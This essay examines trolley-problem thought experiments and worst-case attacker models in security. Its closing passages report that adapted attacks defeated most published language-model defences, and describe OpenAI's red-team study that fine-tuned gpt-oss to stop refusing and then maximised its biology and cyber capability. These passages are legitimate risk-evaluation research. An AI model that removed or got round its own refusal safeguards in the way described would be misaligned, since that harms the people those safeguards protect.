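The bystander and footbridge cases are meant to show that what people may do depends on something besides how many people die and the difference between killing and letting die. But the cases differ from each other in at least three ways. The person on the bridge needs the heavy man's body to stop the tram, while the bystander's plan would work even better if the side track were empty. The person on the bridge also endangers the man with a tram that had no route to him, and has to push him by hand.

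Thomson tried to separate these differences in 1985 by adding a piece of track. The side track now loops back towards the five, so a tram sent down it will still kill them unless it hits the one man and stops. The bystander therefore needs the man to be there. Thomson doubted that a few extra metres of track could matter so much, and thought it was still permissible to throw the switch. If she was right, using someone as a means cannot be what makes the push wrong. Philosophers who disagree can answer that throwing the switch is wrong in the loop case too.

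The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tested the effect of pushing in 2009. When people read that the rescuer would push the man by hand, 31% approved, compared with 63% when the rescuer would drop him through a trapdoor by remote control. The rescuer uses the man's body to stop the tram in both versions. Approval was about as low when the rescuer would push him with a pole, so touch did not explain the difference. Much of the opposition to the usual footbridge case seems to come from what Greene's team called "personal force", meaning force from the rescuer's own muscles. Few people would defend a moral principle based on whether the rescuer used muscular force. Comparing two cases can show that a factor changes people's verdicts, but showing that it should change them takes a further argument.

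Verdicts on the central cases can also shift. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. She imagined that he could also divert the tram onto himself. If he would not be willing to do that, she argued, he may not divert it onto the man on the side track, even when he cannot divert it onto himself.

### Rachels's two drownings

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels used a pair of cases to argue that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thought the opposite view was behind the American Medical Association's 1973 policy, which condemned mercy killing but accepted that doctors could sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die.

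In Rachels's first case, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown. Rachels thought that Jones had behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

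The two cases may match too closely. Jones intended to kill the boy and would have done so if the boy had lifted his head. A reader who condemns both men equally may be judging their characters, which are the same, rather than their actions.

If readers judge only the acts and agree that Smith's is no worse than Jones's, the pair refutes the claim that killing is *always* worse than letting die. Rachels wanted to show that the distinction never matters in itself, including in a hospital. That stronger conclusion also requires an assumption about how moral factors combine.

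### Do moral factors add up?

In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan called this assumption the "ubiquity thesis". It holds that if a factor makes a difference anywhere, it makes a difference everywhere, other things being equal. Kagan traced it to the idea that each factor contributes a fixed amount to an act's moral status, which is the sum of these amounts.

Suppose killing contributes *k* to the wrongness of an act and malice contributes *m*. If an act's wrongness is the sum of these contributions, Smith's act has a wrongness of *k* + *m* and Jones's has *m*. The two are equal only if *k* = 0, which would mean that killing never makes an act worse.

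But the two factors might combine differently. Suppose killing and malice each score 5 when present, and an act's wrongness is the larger of the two scores. Smith and Jones then score 5 each, so their acts are equally wrong, as Rachels thought. A doctor acting from compassion would score 5 for killing a patient and 0 for letting him die. The difference between killing and letting die would matter a great deal in the hospital, but comparing Smith and Jones could not reveal it, because malice alone gives both men a 5.

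These numbers are only an illustration. They show that two rules can give the same verdict on the drownings but have opposite implications for euthanasia.

Frances Kamm states this objection in general form as the principle of contextual interaction, which says that a property may have an effect in one context that it does not have in another. Self-defence is a plausible example. If somebody is attacking you with a knife, it seems to make little moral difference whether you shoot him or keep quiet as he runs towards a hidden pit. It could still make a large moral difference whether you shoot an innocent stranger or fail to warn her about the pit.

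Jonathan Dancy goes further with holism about reasons, the view that a consideration favouring an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against the act. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you discover that he stole it from the library, the fact that you borrowed it from him may be no reason at all to return it to him.

If Dancy is entirely right, a philosopher can't draw a general lesson from a pair of cases and has to examine each new situation separately. Roy Sorensen, who defends thought experiments as a kind of experiment, replies that interactions of this kind are rare. Scientists also work with factors that might interact, and they still learn a lot by changing one at a time. For example, a drug trial is worth running even though the drug might behave differently in people who eat a lot of grapefruit.

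Sorensen's reply supports treating a well-made pair as some evidence about other cases. However, nobody has counted how often moral factors interact. Doctors learned that grapefruit interacts with some drugs by checking, and philosophers can check for moral interactions by repeating the comparison in another context. Someone who wants to use the drownings to change a hospital's rules should compare two compassionate doctors whose patients have asked to die. One doctor gives a lethal injection, and the other switches off a ventilator. The argument becomes stronger if the verdicts are again equal, but if they differ, the drownings were a poor guide to the hospital case.

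This check is especially important in policy arguments because the new context usually includes things that trolley cases leave out, such as public offices, promises and laws, which could change a factor's moral effect.

### Harm to somebody, some day

In every trolley case, the person who acts also knows who will die, so comparing the cases cannot show how much this knowledge matters. The legal philosopher Barbara Fried argues in *What Does Matter?* (2012) that this shared feature has distorted much of moral philosophy. Most of the harm that people do to one another comes from ordinary activities that risk accidents, such as driving, building and selling medicines. Philosophers who rely on trolley cases have developed detailed rules about when somebody may knowingly kill a particular person, but these rules offer little help with risk.

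Driving shows the problem. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 500,000 miles, which at the average rate corresponds to

500,000 × 1.2 / 100,000,000 = 0.006

deaths, or one death for every 167 such drivers. Hardly anyone thinks that a careful person who gets into a car is violating a duty not to kill. But for ten million such drivers the expected number of deaths is 60,000, and a transport ministry can be practically certain that tens of thousands of people will die.

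A ban on killing one person to save five doesn't specify how to treat acts that only risk killing someone. It would forbid driving if it covered every act that might kill someone, but it would leave out nearly everything a transport ministry does if it covered only acts that are certain to kill an identified person.

A defender of trolley cases could design pairs that include risk, as Frick did with his two vaccines. That would answer part of Fried's objection. But most policies that affect safety impose small risks on very large numbers of people and also benefit them. A verdict about one man on a track is weak evidence about how to share those risks and benefits.

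### What people say and what they do

Psychologists, by contrast, use trolley cases to study how people make moral decisions. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) counted 65 original studies using them since 2000, and doubted that the results apply to everyday life. They worry that people don't take the cases seriously, that such situations rarely arise, and that people think about them differently from ordinary moral problems.

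When Bauman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge case and 33% at the bystander case. The two cases therefore differ in how funny they are as well as in the factor under study, which is a problem for comparing them, though laughter doesn't prove that a verdict is unreliable. Amusement also seems to affect the answers. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno found in 2006 that people who had just watched a comedy sketch were more willing to approve of pushing the man.

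The lack of realism may matter less for some purposes than it seems to. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a 2014 article by Natalie Gold, Briony Pulford and Andrew Colman, cites their earlier finding that the usual contrast between diverting and pushing persisted when the victims would lose a job, income or property instead of their lives, although those cases were still imaginary.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared an imaginary choice with a real one. Students at Ghent University first rated, for ten trolley-style dilemmas, how appropriate it would be to harm one person to save more. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a cage of five mice and a cage with a single mouse, both wired to a shock machine. In 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless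 the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

In the imaginary version, 34% of students said they would leave the five mice to suffer, but only 16% did so when the mice were in front of them. Answers to the imaginary case therefore overstated the share of students who would leave the mice to suffer.

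Bostyn and colleagues also reported a less secure finding, that a student's answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the imaginary choice about the mice but not the real one. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 in the imaginary version and by 1.35 in the real one. Only the first figure was statistically significant. But the test statistics imply a 95% range for the second figure of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, so the ten dilemmas may have predicted real and imaginary choices equally well.

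Evans and Brandt (2019) made the general point that researchers must compare two such results directly, not just note that one is significant and the other isn't. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, acknowledged that the two effects did not differ significantly. Plunkett and Greene (2019) also disputed how the Ghent team interpreted the data, but agreed that studying imaginary decisions cannot replace studying real ones.

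Another reason for caution is that the students, on average, thought it 55% likely that no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already run trolley experiments with real consequences, in which participants' choices affected meals for children in Uganda. They also objected that the Ghent team had not measured the students' moral judgements about the mice. A student who pressed the button might have believed it was wrong.

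Later experiments found a stronger connection. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and a larger team had 794 people choose whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. According to the abstract, answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted what people did, but Bostyn calls the link "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

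The participants faced the same choice again after watching the volunteers receive the first shocks. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Others thought that the two volunteers sitting together would suffer less because they had each other. Trolley cases leave out what has already happened to the people involved, so respondents cannot express this concern for fairness over time. The experiment also found no significant effect of how close participants were to the people they might shock.

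Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four or five years earlier. They saw bags of money on the tracks, each representing a real $1 bonus for another participant, and could pull a lever to change which bags the trolley destroyed. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier study were about 13 percentage points more likely to minimise losses consistently in the new one. When Dickinson looked only at dilemmas with bags on both tracks, the difference was about 7 points and could more easily be due to chance. The low stakes also limit what the result can show about life-and-death decisions.

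Together, these experiments suggest that people's answers to imaginary cases only weakly predict what they will do. The experiments don't show that any verdict about the trolley is false, since somebody may be right that pushing the heavy man would be wrong and still push him. The gap between verdicts and behavior matters more when people use a survey of such verdicts to predict how a policy would work or whether the public would accept it.

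### The hijacked aircraft

Germany's highest court dealt with something close to a real trolley problem in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked plane shot down if nothing else could stop the attackers. Parliament had passed the law in response to an incident in January 2003, when an armed man stole a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank before landing safely.

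The government argued, among other things, that the passengers would soon die anyway. The court replied that human life has the same constitutional protection however long it is likely to last. In effect, the court also compared two cases. It found that its main objection, that the state would be treating the passengers as mere objects, did not apply to a plane carrying only the attackers, who were responsible for the danger and could end it by giving up. This is much like McMahan's distinction between the bomber and his daughter. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the constitution then gave the federal government no power to use military weapons for this purpose.

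The judges also questioned the facts that are simply given in a trolley case. Pilots had told them that people on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening on board, and the minister might have only minutes to decide. Passengers might still overpower the attackers.

The court left open whether a pilot who broke the law and fired would be guilty of a crime. Ferdinand von Schirach wrote his play *Terror* about that question. A fighter pilot shoots down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a football stadium, and the audience decides whether to convict him. After a television version in October 2016, about 87% of the German viewers who voted chose to acquit. They were not a random sample, but even a perfect survey would not have shown that the court was wrong, because the viewers judged one pilot after the event, while the court had to decide in advance what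 power a minister should have.

### From trams to self-driving cars

The same constitutional ideas influenced Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the court. One of the 20 rules in its 2017 report prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. The commission also opposed offsetting victims against one another, but said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

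The commission defended these seemingly inconsistent positions with an argument from risk. Before a journey, nobody knows who will be in the car's path and who will be at the side of the road. Suppose each of six people is equally likely to be the one at the side of the road, with the other five ahead of the car. Each then has a 5 in 6 chance of being killed in the accident if the car always continues, and a 1 in 6 chance if it always swerves. A rule of swerving is therefore in everybody's interest when they adopt it, which was not true for the passengers already on a hijacked plane. The argument is weaker when the risks are unequal, for example if cyclists are usually alone and car passengers usually travel in groups.

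Visitors to the Moral Machine, an online survey by Edmond Awad and colleagues, saw pairs of possible outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, and chose who should die. The researchers varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The team published its results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

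The survey used the paired-case method on an enormous scale. It partly answers Kagan's objection because it varied many factors at random, which let the researchers estimate each factor's average effect on people's choices across many situations. But an average can hide interactions between factors. If age mattered a lot when both groups crossed legally but not at all when the children were jaywalking, the average effect of age would be wrong for both situations.

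The survey also forced people to choose between groups. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people usually chose equal treatment when it was an option. The paper reporting the survey noted that the preference for saving the young conflicts directly with the German rule on personal features. The 40 million answers can't settle that conflict, because they show what most visitors to a website would choose, while the commission was asking what the law may permit.

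Some philosophers doubt that trolley cases have much to do with self-driving cars. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016) point to three differences. Engineers, companies and regulators make decisions about cars together and in advance, while the bystander decides alone and immediately. Trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility, which are central after a real crash. The bystander also knows what will happen, while a car has only estimates.

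Johannes Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that attention should move to ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 supports his argument. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misidentified the kind of collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. To avoid dragging her, the car needed to detect that she was underneath it, which required no theory of whom to sacrifice.

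Geoff Keeling (2020) defends the use of trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He accepts that they are not realistic models of crashes, but argues that their purpose is to help identify moral principles, which designers can then apply to situations involving risk.

Suppose that a car is overtaking a cyclist, with a lorry in the next lane. These figures are invented:

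| Position of the car | Cyclist's risk of death | Passenger's risk of death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 4 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 100 million |
| Closer to the lorry | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

Moving closer to the lorry would save about two lives in every 100 million such manoeuvres, but it would double the passenger's risk. Is that fair to the passenger? Does it matter that the passenger chose to travel in the car, or that the cyclist is not endangering anyone? Trolley cases raise similar questions, so Keeling is right that they can be useful. Yet the table also supports Nyholm and Smids, because a designer would have to set a number for how much extra risk the passenger should accept, and a verdict about certain death does not settle that number.

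Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published an algorithm in 2023 that makes this trade-off explicit. It estimates the probability and severity of harm to each road user for every path the car might take. It then chooses a path by combining several principles, including keeping total risk low and giving special weight to whoever is worst off. The researchers tested it in about 2,000 simulated situations.

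Regulators have adopted some of the German commission's limits but have not ranked victims. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life first. If the car cannot avoid endangering people, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The European Union included a similar ban in its 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a broader approach by requiring safety principles designed to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the British government was still gathering evidence on how to write those principles.

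Developers mostly report safety as crash rates. In a 2025 article, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Such a figure is useful even though it does not show what a Waymo car would do in the Moral Machine's hypothetical dilemmas.

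It also leaves ethical questions open. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. The company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal road-safety agency opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time. That question concerns how fast the car approached, before there was any child in the road to save or sacrifice.

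## Worst-case attackers in security threat models

Security engineers use worst cases differently from moral philosophers. The ticking bomb is a single case meant to refute a claim about every case of torture. An engineer wants to establish a claim about every case, for instance that nobody who intercepts a bank's messages can read them. She can't examine every possible eavesdropper, so she describes a very powerful one and tries to show that even he would fail.

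Defending against the most powerful eavesdropper also protects against weaker ones only if they can do nothing that the powerful one can't. A security engineer therefore starts by writing a threat model, which states what she is protecting, from whom, and what she assumes the attacker knows and can do.

### Two standard attackers

Kerckhoffs had practical reasons for assuming that the enemy would steal the cipher machine. An army has to give its machines and manuals to many people, and the enemy may capture or bribe any of them. Replacing the whole system could take years, while changing a key takes minutes. A former official at the National Security Agency (NSA) told the American researcher Steven Bellovin that people there assumed the Kremlin would receive serial number 1 of any new device.

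Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer must not rely on keeping a design secret, though secrecy may well slow an attacker down. The principle does not require publication, but publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. The US government chose its current standard cipher, AES, in 2000 after a public competition in which cryptographers spent years trying to break one another's entries.

In 1983 the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described another standard attacker, for studying protocols. A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that computers exchange, for example to confirm each other's identity. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the whole network. He can read, block or redirect every message and send new ones in anyone's name. But he can't break the cipher, so he can't read an encrypted message unless he has the key. This assumption lets engineers look for mistakes in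 the protocol without also worrying about the cipher.

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that let two users identify each other. They were mainly worried about outsiders. In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest user could impersonate someone else, even though the cipher was sound. He fixed the protocol by adding a name to one message. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years, largely because people had assumed too weak an attacker.

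### The form of a security claim

A typical security claim has the form

for every attacker *A* in class *C*, the probability that *A* succeeds ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is a small number. This is a bound, a limit that holds for every case of a stated kind, including the worst one.

Suppose that a key consists of 128 random zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Let *C* contain every attacker who can only try keys one after another, at no more than 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) guesses a second. Trying them all would take

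2¹²⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ seconds ≈ 10¹⁹ years.

The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. An attacker might be lucky and find the key early, but in one year he could try only about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ keys, so *ε*, his chance of finding it in that year, is about 10⁻¹⁹. If a million such attackers shared the work, their combined chance would be about 10⁻¹³.

The engineer doesn't need to know who the attackers are, what they want or how likely they are to attack. The same calculation applies to a teenager and an intelligence service, as long as both are in *C*.

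The calculation does not cover an attacker who tricks the owner into giving up the key. That attacker makes no guesses, so his chance of success might be 30%, however long the key is. The calculation also assumes that guessing is the only way to attack the cipher itself. Nobody has proved this for AES, but cryptographers trust the cipher because decades of attempts to break it have found little. The best published shortcut against AES with a 128-bit key, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key.

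### When assuming a stronger attacker is safe

An engineer who overestimates the attacker risks only rejecting a defence that would have worked. Cryptographers can easily accept that risk because stronger ciphers require little extra computation. Moving AES from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸ but requires only about 40% more computation.

Many defences do harm of their own, and overestimating the attacker is then no longer the cautious choice. A school that assumes every visitor may be armed can install metal detectors and lock the gates, but parents will then miss assemblies and children will queue outside every morning. A state that tortures detainees for information will torture more people who know nothing if it assumes the worst about them.

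The effort that security measures require can add up quickly. Using a different password for every account is a sensible defence, because a thief who steals one password can't use it elsewhere. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research cites a calculation that someone with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits. That is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. The passwords account for 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which one belongs to which account takes the other 525.

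### Movie-plot threats

The security expert Bruce Schneier coined "movie-plot threats" for detailed stories of particular attacks, such as terrorists spreading anthrax from crop dusters. He complains in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (2005) that defending against such a story "only works if we guess right". A government that spends billions protecting subways has wasted the money if terrorists bomb a bus. Even if the guess is right, the terrorists may just switch to a less protected target. Schneier would rather pay for intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which are useful no matter what the terrorists are planning.

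His objection does not apply to Kerckhoffs's enemy, who represents everybody without the key. A movie plot, by contrast, is a class *C* containing only one attack. Even an excellent defence against that attack may provide no evidence of protection against others.

Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, criticizes more broadly the habit of imagining the worst outcome and acting as if it were certain. People who reason this way often demand proof that the worst outcome is impossible, and they consider only the risks of acting, which is half of a cost-benefit analysis. They can also defend opposite policies equally well. For example, a nuclear power plant might melt down, but a power shortage without it might lead to anarchy.

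Several readers defended worst cases in the comments. Clive Robinson pointed out that disasters come in classes. A lightning strike on a particular building is improbable, but many likelier events can also start a fire, and the same precautions cover them all. Another reader mentioned the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which he blamed partly on planners who thought such a failure could not realistically happen. In 2004, the official commission on the September 11 attacks had similarly listed a failure of imagination among the government's mistakes.

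These replies give planners a good reason to imagine disasters, but Schneier is still right about what to do next. An airport manager who imagines a bomb in a shoe should ask which other hiding places her screening would miss. She learns very little from the exercise if she only makes everyone take off their shoes.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

Herley starts from the observation that a successful break-in shows an account was insecure, but nothing can show that an account is secure, because a break-in may still come. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but someone who thinks such passwords are insecure can always answer that he has been lucky so far.

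Claims that a measure is *enough* are therefore very different from claims that it is *necessary*.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| This measure is enough to keep an account safe | An attacker breaks into an account that uses it |
| An account is insecure without this measure | Nothing |
| This measure will halve break-ins among these users within a year | Break-ins stay the same in a large enough trial |

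Herley makes a similar point about threat models. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will sooner or later reveal the mistake, but no observation will correct a wrong assumption that they can, for instance that they have stolen a website's password file. Organisations keep finding reasons to add rules as new attacks appear but never find a reason to remove any, so users end up with a long list of instructions and no way of knowing which ones matter.

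Herley acknowledges that there are good reasons to keep some measures that make no visible difference. Lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers also adapt, so a weakness that nobody uses today may become the easiest way in once engineers fix the others. And some attacks are too rare to study easily. Suppose that one user in a million falls victim each year and a measure halves that rate. In a year-long trial with ten million users in each group, researchers would expect ten victims without the measure and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

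The lifeboat example also suggests making such claims testable by stating the conditions in which the measure should matter. Investigators can test the claim that "passengers need lifeboats" by comparing what happened on ships that sank, but they cannot refute it by watching safe voyages.

Organisations do sometimes remove a rule, so Herley's ratchet can turn back, at least when the rule has a stated purpose that researchers can test. For years many organisations made employees change their passwords regularly. Researchers then found that people tended to make small, predictable changes, so the new password was often easy to work out from the old one. In 2017 NIST, the US standards institute, advised against regular changes unless there was evidence that somebody had stolen the password. The research showed that regular changes did little for their stated purpose, though nobody had proved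 them unnecessary for security, and everyone already knew they were a nuisance.

Herley's criticism does not affect the key-search calculation, as he says, because that calculation is meant to show only that a random 128-bit key is enough to defeat guessing. The criticism applies much more to politicians who say that a measure is necessary to prevent a disaster. One of his examples is the claim that NSA surveillance is necessary to prevent terrorism.

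### Attacks outside the model

Even a correct proof that a defence is sufficient may leave out attacks that matter. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised "provable security" in cryptography since 2004. They argue that the standard definitions of security overlook many kinds of real attack, and that the word "proof" makes people more confident than they should be. For example, a proof may assume that a device's internal workings stay hidden, although real devices can leak information through physical effects that the proof does not model.

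Koblitz and Menezes also object that some proofs give much weaker guarantees than they seem to. Such a proof usually shows that breaking a system can't be much easier than solving some mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, but the proof allows for the system being 2⁶⁰ times easier to break. The proof then guarantees only 2⁶⁸ steps. At 2⁴⁰ steps a second, that is

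2⁶⁸ / 2⁴⁰ = 2²⁸ seconds ≈ 8.5 years,

instead of 10¹⁹. The system may be far stronger than this, but the proof does not show it.

Verified software has had a similar problem. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security guarantees, describes seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers proved that information could flow through its storage only in ways its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in common processors that let information leak anyway. The proof had assumed a processor without this flaw.

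The cryptographer Oded Goldreich defended rigorous analysis in a sharp 2006 reply to Koblitz and Menezes. The best defence of proofs is probably that they make people write down their assumptions. When an attack succeeds against a system with a valid proof, engineers know that one of the assumptions must be false and can look for it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), another version of the same survey, compares this to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which counterexamples lead mathematicians to improve their theorems. This is a good reason to keep proving things, but it is less reassuring for people who are using the system when the counterexample is found.

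Machine-learning researchers have had a related argument about the attackers they imagine. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label one object as another. By 2018 researchers had written hundreds of papers on defences against an attacker who may make only such tiny changes. Justin Gilmer and colleagues then asked who this attacker would be in practice. Somebody who wants to get a forbidden picture past a website's filter can change it as much as he likes, or use a different picture, as long as people can still see what it shows.

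Researchers often let this imaginary attacker know everything about the classifier, but they forbid him to make large changes. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they can make large changes. A defence that stops the imaginary attacker may therefore fail against someone who knows much less but makes larger changes. If a classifier fails against the imaginary attacker, that still refutes any claim that it can withstand small changes.

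Nicholas Carlini and other researchers replied in 2019 that there are reasons besides security to study attackers who make tiny changes to an input. Such changes test how a system behaves in the worst case and reveal differences between machine and human vision. Both reasons hold even if nobody carries out the attack. But Gilmer and colleagues were right to object to papers that cited security as their reason without specifying who the attacker was.

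Research on language models shows why designers should assume that the attacker knows the defence. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities retested 12 published defences for language models, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

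### Fixing the attacker in advance

A nuclear power plant can't prepare for every imaginable attacker, because each additional one may require more guards, and some would require an army. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore decides which attackers a plant must withstand. Its rules have contained these "design basis threats" since 1979. The NRC says they describe the general attributes of people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material, and that a plant's defences must stop such people "with high assurance".

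The NRC's *Threat Assessment* describes the sabotage version of the design basis threat as a "reasonable hypothetical threat", which is less severe than the worst imaginable. The commission made it more demanding after September 11, 2001. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires plants to prepare for several coordinated groups of attackers who enter at different points, may have help from an employee and are willing to die. As World Nuclear News reported in *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, the rule covers attacks by land, water and internet but not from the air. One group had petitioned for shields around reactors that could withstand a jumbo jet, but the commission thought airports and airlines were better placed to prevent such an attack.

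Some members of the public also wanted plants to prepare for about as many attackers as the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC disagreed, and pointed out that one official report had counted four separate hijackings while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The first count gives about five attackers per attack, and the second gives 19. The NRC keeps the number it eventually chose secret from potential attackers, so outsiders can't judge whether it is high enough.

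The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test was what private guards "should reasonably have to defend" against, with the government responsible for anything worse. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the assumed attacker depend partly on what the defenders can afford. In 2006 Congress's audit office criticised the commission for sending its draft to the nuclear industry for comment at an early stage. The office thought this created the appearance that the commission had been guided by what companies found feasible rather than by the threat.

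Defining a fixed attacker still has advantages. Plants can hold mock attacks to see whether their guards would win, and a company can show that a particular fence or patrol is unnecessary. This is the sort of evidence Herley wanted. A plant that passes has shown that it can probably stop the attackers described in the rule, but not whether it could stop a larger group.

Regulators and others currently dispute how much evidence of this kind is enough. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes keeping the design basis threat as the standard but cutting tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack only once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes other rules, such as those on drug testing, would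 save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. When the NRC announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected the threats of the past.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, opposes the plan. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, says the aim is simply to save reactor owners money. He also objects that owners could replace their armed guards with local police, who might arrive late and lack the training. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order.

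In the earlier formula, the proposal does not change the class *C* but may change *ε*. The assumed attackers would be the same, but the guards would practise less against them. Whether the guards would become worse at stopping them is an empirical question, and fewer exercises would also make it harder to answer.

### A worst-case estimate for an open-weight AI model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model with open weights. Anyone can download the numbers that make up such a model, run it on their own computers and train it further. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo that training, and the company can't take the model back.

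Developers had usually tested how often an open model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the released version, whereas a determined attacker would modify the model first. The OpenAI team therefore acted as the attacker, training the larger version of gpt-oss until it almost never refused and then trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

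In OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss, the attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build an equally good model from scratch. That leaves out the richest states and companies, but an organisation that can build its own model has less need of OpenAI's.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and of open models from other companies. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

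| Tests | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any | Not compared |

The extra training made little difference in the cybersecurity tests, which included hacking contests and five simulated computer networks. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a task in the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI took this conclusion into account when it decided to release the model.

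As in the argument about the 128-bit key, OpenAI wanted to know what the most capable attacker of a certain kind could achieve. But the key-search calculation covers every attacker who guesses keys, while OpenAI's experiment shows only what one team achieved. Another team might do better, so the result is strictly a minimum for the worst case. It is also a rough maximum only if no attacker of that kind could have done much better.

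Some evidence suggests that the team came close. They used OpenAI's best training methods, and none of the additional techniques they tried in cybersecurity improved the scores by more than four percentage points. But they admit they may have fallen short. Their training data were limited, their software tools were simple, and they did not restore the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. Most of the tests also substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

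One of the paper's shortcuts makes its risk comparison more cautious. The team did not give the other open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

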